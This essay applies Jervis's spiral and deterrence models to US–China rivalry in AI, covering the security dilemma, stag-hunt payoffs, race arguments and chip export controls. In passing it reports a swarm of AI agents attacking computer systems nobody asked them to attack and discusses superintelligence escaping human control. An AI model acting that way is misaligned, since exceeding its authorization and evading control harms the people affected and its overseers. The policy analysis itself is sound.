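# Spiral and deterrence models of rivalry applied to US–China competition in AI

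## What the spiral and deterrence models say

The spiral and deterrence models are two explanations of how rival states come into conflict. The American political scientist Robert Jervis compared them in 1976, in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, during a long debate among scholars and officials over how to handle the Soviet Union. In the spiral model, states that mainly want security frighten each other into hostility, so pressure makes matters worse. In the deterrence model, conciliation makes matters worse because a state that wants to expand sees concessions as weakness. Because the models lead to nearly opposite advice, anyone who applies them to US–China competition in artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide which one fits.

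Suppose China starts building a computing cluster several times the size of any in the United States. Such a cluster is a site where a very large number of specialized chips work together to train AI systems. American officials could conclude that China fears falling behind a stronger rival and is spending heavily to avoid ending up at its mercy, or that China means to get ahead and use its lead against others. The chips, power lines and cooling plant would look the same either way. If China is acting out of fear, cutting off its supply of chips confirms that fear and gives it a reason to build faster. If China means to use its lead against others, leaving the supply open helps an opponent and suggests to Beijing that Washington will not resist. Chinese officials would face the same problem if the United States were building the cluster.

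How much this matters depends on what such a cluster might produce. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most mental work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in all important fields. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in AI large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how AGI might lead to the other two. In their account, AI systems that help design better AI systems could set off rapid, self-reinforcing progress, and whoever came out of it first might be able to take over the world. They argue that this possibility alone risks an intense arms race. They also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead.

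### The security dilemma

Both models grew out of the "security dilemma", a term that John Herz, a German-born political scientist, introduced in 1950. Groups with no authority above them have to worry about attack, so they gather power to protect themselves. This makes their neighbors less secure, the neighbors prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats. The British historian Herbert Butterfield described a similar predicament in 1951, which he called "Hobbesian fear". Butterfield saw no way for statesmen to escape it, but Herz thought that rivals could come to see the fear behind each other's hostility. Herz also thought that some conflicts had nothing to do with fear, and gave Nazi Germany as an example of a state driven by ambition. Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler, in the *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* that Immerman, Labrosse and colleagues organized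 in 2022, trace Jervis's spiral model back to Butterfield's fear and the deterrence model back to Herz's exception for states driven by ambition.

Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gave the security dilemma its standard form: many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Private citizens rarely face this problem, since a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to protect its shipping lanes, but such a navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while British superiority posed no comparable risk to Germany. Grey was half right, because the Germans knew that Britain could seize their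 colonies and cut off their trade in any quarrel.

Even leaders who sincerely accept the status quo cannot bind their successors to it, so a rival who reads their intentions correctly today still has to prepare for what later leaders may do. Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on how easy attack is compared with defense and on whether other states can tell the two apart.

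### How a spiral runs

If both governments in the cluster example want mainly to be safe, Chinese officials order the cluster because they fear an American lead. American officials read the order as a bid for dominance and restrict chip sales, expecting this to make Beijing more cautious. Chinese officials believe they were only protecting themselves, so they see the restriction as an attempt to keep China weak and put more money into the cluster. American officials know their own motives were defensive and mistakenly assume that Beijing knows it too, so they think only aggression can explain its reaction. They conclude that the first restrictions were too mild and add more.

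Jervis found this reasoning almost word for word in the United States Senate in 1949. Secretary of State Dean Acheson, defending the treaty that created NATO, told a senator that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when no one pursues them. The senator compared the treaty to a law against burglary. Neither considered that the Soviet government might be afraid. The same reasoning had worse results a year later, when American troops moved toward the Yalu River, on China's border with Korea. Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he believed the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. *War and Misperception* (Jervis 1988) recounts that when China did intervene, American leaders took this as proof of unremitting hostility.

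Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reduced the spiral model to a single error in a student handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. A state punishes another, expecting its behavior to improve, but the punishment makes it worse. Two sides with only minor differences can end up at war this way, and the prescription is to conciliate. Van Evera gives three reasons why governments make this error. People in general excuse their own aggressive acts as forced on them and see other people's as chosen. Schoolbooks and public speech leave out the injuries a nation has done to others, so its citizens cannot understand the resulting grievances. And leaders often believe that states give way to threats, when threatened states more commonly band together or arm against the state threatening them.

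A spiral can also occur without any error. Van Evera's second handout, *Three Types of Spirals*, separates spirals caused by blunders from those caused by the security dilemma proper. In the latter, a state knows that its measures threaten others and expects a hostile response, but goes ahead because it sees no other way to be safe. Van Evera calls this tragedy and would reserve the name "spiral model" for the blunders. Jervis used the term more broadly and told Wheeler in a 2014 interview that the spiral model and the security dilemma meant the same thing. The difference has some practical importance because better information about the other side can end a spiral caused by blunders, but does not help two governments that already fully understand each other and still cannot both be safe.

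### How appeasement fails

Now assume that the Chinese government wants to dominate and will take serious risks to do so. American officials interpret the cluster as a sign of fear and try to calm it with a concession, such as loosening chip restrictions or delaying a cluster of their own. Chinese officials know that they were not afraid and conclude that American officials probably were, so they demand more and add threats. Eventually American officials change course and issue a warning that they mean. By then Chinese officials have learned to discount American warnings, and they push further than the United States will tolerate.

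Van Evera describes two misperceptions in the deterrence model and one in the spiral model. In the deterrence model, the conciliatory state wrongly expects gratitude or restraint, and its rival then wrongly expects the retreat to continue. The model prescribes firmness from the start to prevent both mistakes.

The two models do not cover every possibility. Threats may help or hurt, concessions may help or hurt, and Van Evera lists all four combinations:

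| | Concessions improve the rival's behavior | Concessions make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Threats improve the rival's behavior** | Either policy works | Threats work, concessions backfire (deterrence model) |
| **Threats make it worse** | Concessions work, threats backfire (spiral model) | Neither policy works |

If threats and concessions would both work, the choice between them matters little. If neither would work, a government can only look for the less harmful one. Van Evera thinks that cases where only threats would work and cases where only concessions would work are both common, and in those cases the choice determines whether the policy succeeds or does damage.

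For Van Evera, the main question is whether the other state is an aggressor and whether it knows that it is one. Threats are safest against an aggressor that knows, since it is probing to find out whether others have recognized its aims. Conciliation may be safer with an aggressor that does not see itself as one. Van Evera's example is Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II, which forgot each aggressive act as soon as it was over. It also matters whether the other state's demands are legitimate and whether it believes they are. Giving in to a demand that both sides know is illegitimate sets a wide precedent. The other state's strength is relevant because a strong state is more likely to attribute a concession to its own threats. Another consideration is whether the resource conceded is cumulative, meaning that whoever gains it can use it to take more.

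China is strong, and advanced chips seem to be a cumulative gain, since they are used to build the systems that would strengthen its position in the next dispute. Both points make a mistaken concession more harmful, but whether a given concession would be a mistake still depends mostly on what Beijing wants.

### 1914 and the 1930s

Jervis sometimes called the spiral and deterrence models the World War I and World War II models, after the war usually used to illustrate each. In the usual account of 1914, the European powers exaggerated each other's hostility and relied on threats to keep the peace, until Germany and Austria attacked because they believed their position would worsen if they waited. In the 1930s, British leaders tried to settle what they thought were Hitler's limited and partly legitimate grievances. As late as the summer of 1939, Hitler doubted that Britain would fight. What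 the British believed about the causes of the first war had inclined them to see Germany as frightened in the years before the second.

Neither world war fits its model very well, as Jervis conceded. The Second World War would have come even if the two sides had understood each other, because neither would have made the concessions that peace required, but Britain and France would have fought earlier and on better terms. Historians still cannot say whether Britain misjudged German intentions in 1914, and Jervis thought that Germany's power and restlessness made it a menace whatever its aims. Evidence that German leaders deliberately chose war does not settle the question. Glaser (1992) points out in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* that to discredit the spiral model, one would also have to show that they chose it for reasons other than insecurity.

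A run of hostile moves and countermoves can come from incompatible aims rather than a spiral. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s and ended in an American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor. Jervis denies that the spiral model explains this. Japan was willing to risk defeat rather than give up dominating China, and the United States was willing to fight rather than let Japan succeed, so the exchange of threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. A sequence of American chip restrictions and Chinese countermeasures could reflect either a spiral or an existing conflict of this kind, and the sequence alone would not show which.

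### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

Jervis used two games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, to distinguish the two situations. One is the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. In the tables below, "hold back" means accepting limits on the most dangerous AI work and "race" means ignoring them. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American ranking first in each pair.

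**Stag hunt**

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in the order of each side's top two preferences. In the stag hunt, each side likes mutual restraint best and races only because it fears that the other will. Each side in the prisoner's dilemma would most like to race while the other holds back, so it has an offensive motive as well as a defensive one. In a single round of that game, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does.

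So whether officials face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether they prefer mutual restraint or a lone lead. They will prefer the lead if they want a decisive strategic advantage and think that leading alone would bring one. They have reason to prefer restraint if they think that a superintelligence built in haste might escape human control, the danger that worries Rendall and colleagues most.

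Even in a stag hunt, restraint requires some confidence in the other side. If the ranks are treated as measures of value and *p* is the chance that China holds back, then holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to the United States and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back therefore pays only if *p* is at least one half. If being left behind is a disaster, worth −10 instead of 1, the ranking is unchanged and the game is still a stag hunt, but *p* must be at least 12/13, or about 92 percent. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. That fear was central to the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program believed that the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters believed that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe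 becomes all but certain." Two states that both prefer mutual restraint may race anyway if each sees second place in AI as a catastrophe. Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, later built formal models of how much trust such states need.

Repetition can make cooperation easier in a prisoner's dilemma because each side can punish cheating in the next round. Jervis therefore recommends breaking large bargains into many small ones. But if officials expect a race to end in permanent dominance, they see little prospect of a next round. If they come to fear a full race more than being left behind, the game becomes Chicken, in which both sides want to avoid a full race but each tries to convince the other that it will not be the one to back down.

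Governments do not always consider every possible outcome. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It ranked three outcomes: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build and end up poorer and no safer. The memorandum recommended building and did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

### A disagreement about the Soviet Union

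Jervis (1968) argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that Cold War advocates of conciliation and advocates of firmness disagreed because of "differing perceptions of Soviet intentions", not because of different values, methods or general views of how states behave. Both camps could accept that a frightened state takes threats as aggression and that an ambitious one takes concessions as weakness, but they disagreed about which kind of state the Soviet Union was. Jervis complained that the spiral theorists mostly assumed it was a satisfied power and gave little or no evidence. He repeated the diagnosis in 1988.

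If Jervis was right, general arguments about appeasement or arms races will not settle how to treat China in AI. Two people can accept the same theory and still want opposite policies because one thinks Beijing wants security and the other thinks it wants control. Evidence about China's aims would help, but people tend to fit new evidence to the image they already have. Jervis thinks this can be logical, as when someone with good grounds for believing a state is aggressive distrusts its friendly gestures. People who judged Hitler correctly did not necessarily reason better than those who misjudged him. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, saw early that Germany meant to overturn the status quo. He said this was because he knew the Germans better than the military departments did, but Jervis could find no clear sign that Vansittart had more evidence.

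Jervis thought states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because crises and new weapons attract attention and quiet restraint does not. This is a weak reason to lean toward the spiral reading in a new case, because the particular rival may be an exception to the general tendency. Domsalla, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, quotes more useful advice from the 1976 book, which is that people who debate policy should ask themselves what the adversary could do that they would count as evidence against their own view.

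Glaser objected to classing a state as either frightened or ambitious, since it can be both. Jervis later described a "deep security dilemma" in which both sides would be satisfied with security, but no available arrangement can make both secure.

### The deterrence model and deterrence as a policy

The name "deterrence model" causes much confusion. Deterrence is a policy in which a state tries to prevent an action by threatening to punish it or to make it fail. Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, describes deterrence by punishment as a calculation by the rival, who holds off when the expected punishment outweighs the expected gain. The expected punishment depends on how much the rival thinks it would suffer and how likely it thinks the state is to carry out the threat. A rival need not be an aggressor to be deterred, since a frightened state can make the same calculation.

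The deterrence model rests on strong assumptions about the adversary. According to Glaser, it assumes that the adversary is highly expansionist, shares few interests with the defending state, knows that the defender is content with the status quo, takes concessions as weakness, and treats a retreat on one issue as a sign of what will happen on others. Deterrence theory in general barely covers these points, so a person may reject the model and still want to deter China from a particular act, such as an attack on American data centers.

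In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose a race with China and think that talk of one breeds mistrust, yet they recommend deterrence alongside cooperation. They discuss a scheme called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each side threatens to sabotage any project of the other's that comes close to a decisive strategic advantage, so both have a reason to go slowly. They accept that such threats risk military escalation and would probably delay the most advanced systems rather than stop them for good.

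Threats can also fail against any kind of rival if the state making them misjudges what the other side values or expects. Theodore Roosevelt warned the factions in a Cuban conflict that he would send troops if they raided American property. Each faction thought American troops would help its own side, so both began raiding the property. Japan's leaders in 1941 never doubted that an attack on Pearl Harbor would mean war, but many expected a limited war that the United States would agree to settle.

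A government can rarely be sure which kind of rival it faces, so Jervis wanted policies that would not fail disastrously if the diagnosis was wrong. They should be firm enough that an aggressor would see no opening and reassuring enough that a frightened state would not arm further. He added that neither officials nor scholars had fully worked out how to do this.

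## The case that mutual fear drives the AI rivalry

People who read the AI rivalry as a spiral think the United States and China are frightening each other into a contest that neither needs. Chris Meserole (2018) gave an early version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*. New military technology worsens the security dilemma because governments do not know how a rival will use it or how powerful it will become. In the 1930s the major powers knew roughly what radar, mechanized artillery and aircraft could do, but they did not know how armies would use them in battle until Germany overran Poland and France. Early in the Cold War, Washington and Moscow each feared that the other would build more powerful missiles. AI raises both uncertainties. Meserole worried that strict export controls on both sides would make matters worse, because open trade lets each government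 learn what the other's industry can do.

Later writers have filled out the case, which comes down to four claims:

1. Both governments would accept parity in AI if parity were safe.
2. Each takes the other's build-up for a bid for dominance.
3. Officials who believe that the first state to reach superintelligence will win a decisive strategic advantage cannot afford to come second, so their fear turns into racing.
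4. By racing, and by announcing that a race is on, they push the other side into one.

### How each side reads the other

The view that mutual fear drives the AI rivalry has supporters in China. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, explains the rivalry using John Herz's account of the security dilemma. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao 2025) starts from the fact that no binding treaty covers AI and no body has authority over it. In Xiao's account, China's rise and programs such as the industrial plan Made in China 2025 led American officials to fear for their country's global leadership. They responded with investment screening, export controls and restrictions on named Chinese firms, which they justified on national security grounds. The Chinese side saw these measures as an attempt to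 contain China and deny it a legitimate right to develop. Xiao thinks the measures and the reaction to them have made no one safer.

Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, recalls that for much of the past decade Chinese and American researchers went to the same conferences and came to share principles such as meaningful human control. Xiao ties the decline in relations since then to American officials increasingly treating AI as a matter of national security. Officials now judge any proposal for joint work by whether it helps the other side, so the two countries do little together to address the many worries they share about AI. Western governments expect rules and transparency to build trust, while Chinese officials more often want trust in place before they cooperate. If Xiao is right about this, an American offer of inspections and a Chinese request for goodwill could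 each look like stalling to the other side.

A spiral normally starts when one government does something that alarms the other, but with AI, a software fault might be enough. Xiao warns in *Beyond the AI Race* that a malfunction can look like a deliberate attack, and that AI systems act so fast that officials have little time to find out which it was.

Xiao's essays are better evidence of how Chinese specialists see American policy than of what the Chinese government wants. They put most of the blame for the downturn in relations on Washington. A Chinese government with expansionist aims would find this view as useful as one without them, since it implies that the United States should ease its controls.

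Still, Beijing does not have to misread Washington much to be suspicious of it. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by declaring a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out. The spiral model fits only if Americans want dominance mainly because they think they would be unsafe without it.

### How fear becomes a race

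Many American advocates of racing give safety as their reason. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls their outlook the "dominance doctrine". Its adherents expect AI systems to take over AI research, so that even a small lead keeps growing. They think the leader could then develop weapons and defenses good enough to neutralize a rival's nuclear forces, and could shut down every other AI program by force or threat. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written hopefully of an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. A state that believes all this has reason to race even if it has no wish to expand.

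Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, calls the story of a US–China race to this prize a "dangerous fiction". In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he finds it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader hold its advantage indefinitely. But he argues that China has not entered the race. He and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that the contest to reach AGI was between American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) had already treated the race narrative as a source of risk in its own right, alongside the risks of an actual race, in *An AI race for strategic advantage*.

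On this view, the story of a race to superintelligence is dangerous because it can be self-fulfilling. American officials say that whoever gets there first will dominate. They then loosen safety rules at home and restrict what China can buy. Chinese officials conclude that well-informed Americans believe superintelligence would bring dominance and intend to get it first. Either conclusion gives China a reason to speed up, and when it does, the Americans who warned of a race appear to have been right.

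Some evidence supports one part of this process, the weakening of people in China who favor restraint. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made life very hard for those in China arguing for safety guardrails. This single remark does not show that any Chinese policy changed.

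### The Manhattan Trap

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the race story is false. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept its main assumptions but argue that racing would still be a mistake. The title refers to a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a crash program to acquire AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project.

The case for racing depends on two assumptions. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed rivals. The other is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean, and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman adopt both assumptions without defending them and ask what a race would look like if they held.

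It would begin with a serious risk of war. If an American project could take away China's ability to retaliate, China would have reason to stop it before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centers. The United States could escape this danger in three ways, none of them comfortable:

- China might not understand what was at stake. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to hurry.
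- The United States might hide the project. That would be very hard, because a project of this size needs conspicuous data centers, a great deal of power and many researchers.
- China might expect to win the race itself. But then the race would be close, and the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

Theft by Chinese spies would shrink the American lead in AI, but secrecy good enough to prevent it would give Beijing more reason to attack.

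Katzke and Futerman find some support for this in a role-playing exercise. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) report that running a game called Intelligence Rising made them more worried that a state falling behind would launch a risky attack once a rival was about to deploy radically transformative AI. Players do not suffer the consequences of the wars they start, so the game is better evidence that people would consider such an attack than of how often governments would launch one.

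Even if the United States avoids war, its advantage would have to arrive suddenly to be decisive, because slow progress would give rivals time to copy the work or interfere. But sudden progress leaves the least time to work out how to control the AI system, and any system able to overpower the world's militaries could also overpower the country that built it.

Even an obedient system would give whoever controlled it the same decisive advantage over other Americans that it gave the United States over China. That controller could be a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment. Katzke and Futerman therefore doubt that a race to protect liberal democracy would leave it intact.

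They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. Their example gives a state 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table matches this description only if the second number in each cell belongs to the player choosing the row.) If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice once *p* exceeds one ninth, or about 11 percent. They therefore think that even far from perfect inspections could support an agreement.

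The threshold is low because being left behind is only slightly worse in the example than a race between both sides. Yet Katzke and Futerman also say that a state at a rival's mercy has met its worst case. If being left behind is worth −10, the threshold rises to about 58 percent. They can reply that a race would be nearly as bad, since it could end in war or in a system nobody controls. So the amount of trust the two governments need depends on how dangerous their officials think a race would be.

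In another of their examples, American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If they regard the two outcomes as equally bad, they will build it. An agreement changes their decision only if it convinces them that the chance of China building one is below 10 percent.

### The dangers that Rendall and colleagues describe

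The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* depends on winning the race bringing a real advantage. Rendall and colleagues leave open whether it would, but still oppose racing because it could leave the United States overtaken, at war, or unable to control the AI it had built.

The risk of being overtaken is, on its own, the weakest of these reasons against racing. At most one country can win a race, and it might be China, but China could also overtake a United States that held back. The risk counts against racing only if an American sprint would draw in a China that would otherwise have stayed out. Rendall and colleagues think it might, writing that China "may feel compelled" to race if the American story takes hold.

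They are more cautious about predicting war than Katzke and Futerman. Governments have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to pull decisively ahead. But most leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, so they are less likely to attack over it. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program, and missile strikes would mean attacking a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon also thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent.

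The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a visible runaway advance in a rival's AI might seem at least as threatening. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war. A race would also speed up military AI, leave less time for decisions in a crisis and perhaps tempt a weaker state to automate its nuclear launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Because nobody can measure AI power well, two governments could go to war, each expecting to win. The danger of war fits the spiral model closely because none of this requires either side to want conquest.

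The risk of losing control of the technology has no close parallel in earlier arms races. An AI system may pursue goals its makers did not intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. Of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A race would divert time and money from work on alignment, encourage secrecy and make it harder for Chinese and American scientists to cooperate. Officials who regard second place as intolerable might knowingly accept a high risk of losing control.

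Aschenbrenner argues, by contrast, that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down near the end of the race and make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes China will do nothing while the United States pulls ahead, and that Washington will then choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would prioritize safety in this way.

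Whatever their ambitions, rivals also share an interest in preventing loss of control, because neither government gains if the other builds a system that escapes. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which help prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want governments to share alignment methods in the same way, and think doing so would also signal a wish to avoid a race.

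### Whether a spiral has begun

The spiral argument depends mostly on the belief that AI offers a decisive prize. Without that belief, the United States and China would still compete over AI, as they do over many technologies, but neither would have to treat second place as a disaster.

There are good reasons to doubt that winning the AI race would bring a lasting advantage. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that Chinese AI developers are behind American ones but not by years. Commentary in Lawfare argues that rivals copy AI advances so quickly that racing ahead often helps them. If that is right, the race is based on a mistaken belief that a lead would last.

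If superintelligence really would let one country dominate the other, it is harder to believe that two governments aware of this would settle for parity. Even if their AI programs were equally good, a single breakthrough could let either one dominate, so neither would be safe. That would be a deep security dilemma unless both could stop short of superintelligence and prove it to each other. The remedy spiral theorists propose should therefore depend on whether they think this danger is real. If it is a fiction, correcting the governments' beliefs would help, but if it is real, the two countries need an agreement with inspections.

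The claim that China is not racing also needs care, because sources disagree. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The Wire China essay reports no sign of a large state project to build AGI. But *Wuhan's AI Development*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, describes a race to AGI and counts the Chinese government among those who share the goal.

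If China is not racing to build superintelligence, Americans who describe a Chinese sprint are wrong, and that kind of misreading can start a spiral. But a spiral also requires China to respond in kind. Rendall and colleagues doubt that even Washington is racing consistently, since it has repeatedly relaxed its limits on chip sales to China. Their argument about superintelligence is therefore mainly a warning about what could happen. The case that a spiral is already under way is stronger for chips, where Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese retaliation as a snowball effect.

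Chinese restraint would not prove that Beijing is content, either. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close or that current methods will lead to it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that an all-out bet on computing power would make little sense for Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips and less capital. An ambitious government with the same doubts and the same shortage of chips would also hold back. Restraint would be much stronger evidence of China's aims if its leaders believed that superintelligence was within reach and still chose not to pursue it.

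Timing is also a problem for the claim that American talk of an AI race is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Transformer dates American fears of losing such a race to 2017, so if China has still not entered a race to AGI, years of this talk have not produced one. Proponents can reply that the talk will matter once Chinese leaders take superintelligence seriously. But AI progress itself may persuade them to do so, and Beijing might then race regardless of what American officials had said.

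### The objection that the argument assumes good intentions

Jervis complained that Cold War spiral theorists took for granted a rival satisfied with the status quo, and the same complaint applies here. Katzke and Futerman openly assume that states put their own security first. They can defend this assumption for the United States, because advocates of racing say America must race to protect itself. But these advocates rarely attribute the same motive to China, and many want to race because they expect Beijing to use superintelligence to dominate. The assumption therefore needs separate evidence for China.

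Part of the argument holds without it. Suppose that the United States holds back and China must decide whether to build a superintelligence alone. Let *q* be the chance that the attempt ends in catastrophe, through war or loss of control, and let catastrophe be worth 0. If China wants only security, domination and safe mutual restraint are worth the same to it, say 10. Building is then worth 10(1 − *q*), so any risk of catastrophe is a reason to hold back. If China wants to dominate, it might value domination at 10 and mutual restraint at 6, and it would then hold back only if *q* were above 40 percent.

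Katzke and Futerman say that both states would prefer restraint if the danger were anything more than negligible. That is true of security seekers, but an expansionist state would hold back only if it believed the danger was much greater. A Chinese leader who wanted to dominate, and who put the chance of catastrophe at one in twenty, would build the AI anyway. Rendall and colleagues can therefore urge both governments to fear a race without first proving that Beijing is peaceful, but only if the risks are large and leaders believe in them.

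## The case that the AI rivalry must be met with strength

People who want the United States to meet China's AI program with strength doubt that reassurance would work, because they think China's leaders want more than safety. Their case has three premises:

1. The Chinese leadership has aims that a lead in AI would serve.
2. If the United States held back on its own, China would take advantage.
3. A clear American lead would discourage Chinese aggression, buy time to make AI safe, or both.

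Dario Amodei recently made this case as part of a plea to slow down AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He wants developers to take longer over safety while democracies stay ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, explains that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei thinks that if China led, its projects would run risks that American companies are working to prevent, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

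### Schweller's objection to the spiral model

The political scientist Randall Schweller supplied much of the theory behind this position in a 1996 article, *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias*. If every state wanted only to be safe, he argued, states would have little to fear from one another and therefore little reason to arm or fight. He concluded that serious insecurity usually starts with a state that wants something others have.

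Anyone who blames the AI rivalry on mutual fear has to explain what each government fears. Supporters of a policy of strength say the American government fears that China's leaders would use a lead in AI if they had one.

Schweller's objection works well against the assumption that both governments are harmless and know it, but less well against the claim that neither can be sure of the other. In the stag hunt where being left behind was a disaster, a one-in-ten chance that China's leaders were expansionist would be enough to make the American government race, even if those leaders in fact wanted only security.

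### What China's leaders might do with a lead

Amodei's company, Anthropic, presents its evidence of Chinese ambition in *2028* (2026). The Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, and security agencies in Xinjiang have combined facial recognition, biometric data and intercepted communications to control ethnic minorities. Dictatorships have always needed many people to carry out this kind of repression, and Anthropic thinks powerful AI could remove that limit. The company also cites China's hacking of foreign governments and businesses, and military strategists who expect AI to help China's forces catch up with and then surpass America's. The Chinese military already buys commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

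Other analysts reach similar conclusions about China's aims without starting from AI. In *The Long Game* (2021), Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, used Communist Party texts to argue that Beijing has a long-standing strategy to displace the United States, first in Asia and then globally.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects to Amodei's version on the grounds that authoritarianism concerns how a government treats its own people, while other countries need to know whether China is aggressive. Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. The objection is right about Xinjiang, which is strong evidence of what the Party would do with better AI at home but weak evidence of the risks it would run abroad. China's hacking and military programs are more relevant, but states that mainly want security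 also spy and modernize their armed forces. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* is harsher, and compares Anthropic's confidence about China to religious dogma.

Amodei also makes an argument that does not depend on China being especially aggressive. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released models close to the best American ones in January 2025, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the releases made export controls "even more existentially important" (quoted in ChinaTalk). He argued that even if the two countries had equally good AI, China could put more of its talent and money into military uses, and it has a larger industrial base to build the weapons. If he is right, parity in AI would leave the United States behind in military power, so it would need a lead in AI to be safe, even if it had no wish to expand.

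Sir Edward Grey made the same kind of claim about the British navy before 1914, and the Germans had good reason not to be reassured by it.

### Why American restraint might go unreturned

The American case for restricting chip sales depends less on the signal a concession would send China than on the chips China would get. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Selling the chips would therefore do harm even if Beijing took the sale as a friendly gesture. This makes the case for controls stronger than the deterrence model itself, because it also appeals to people who are unsure about China's present leaders and worry about later ones.

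China is much further behind in chips than in AI models. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips provide only 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Yet it puts the best American models only several months or so ahead of the best Chinese ones. It explains the difference mainly by the ways in which Chinese developers get around American limits:

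- **Smuggling.** Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.
- **Data centers abroad.** Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. American rules cover the sale of chips but not their use from a distance.
- **Distillation.** Developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

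China's commerce ministry rejects the last charge. It regards distillation as a normal technical and commercial matter that Washington has politicized, according to People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

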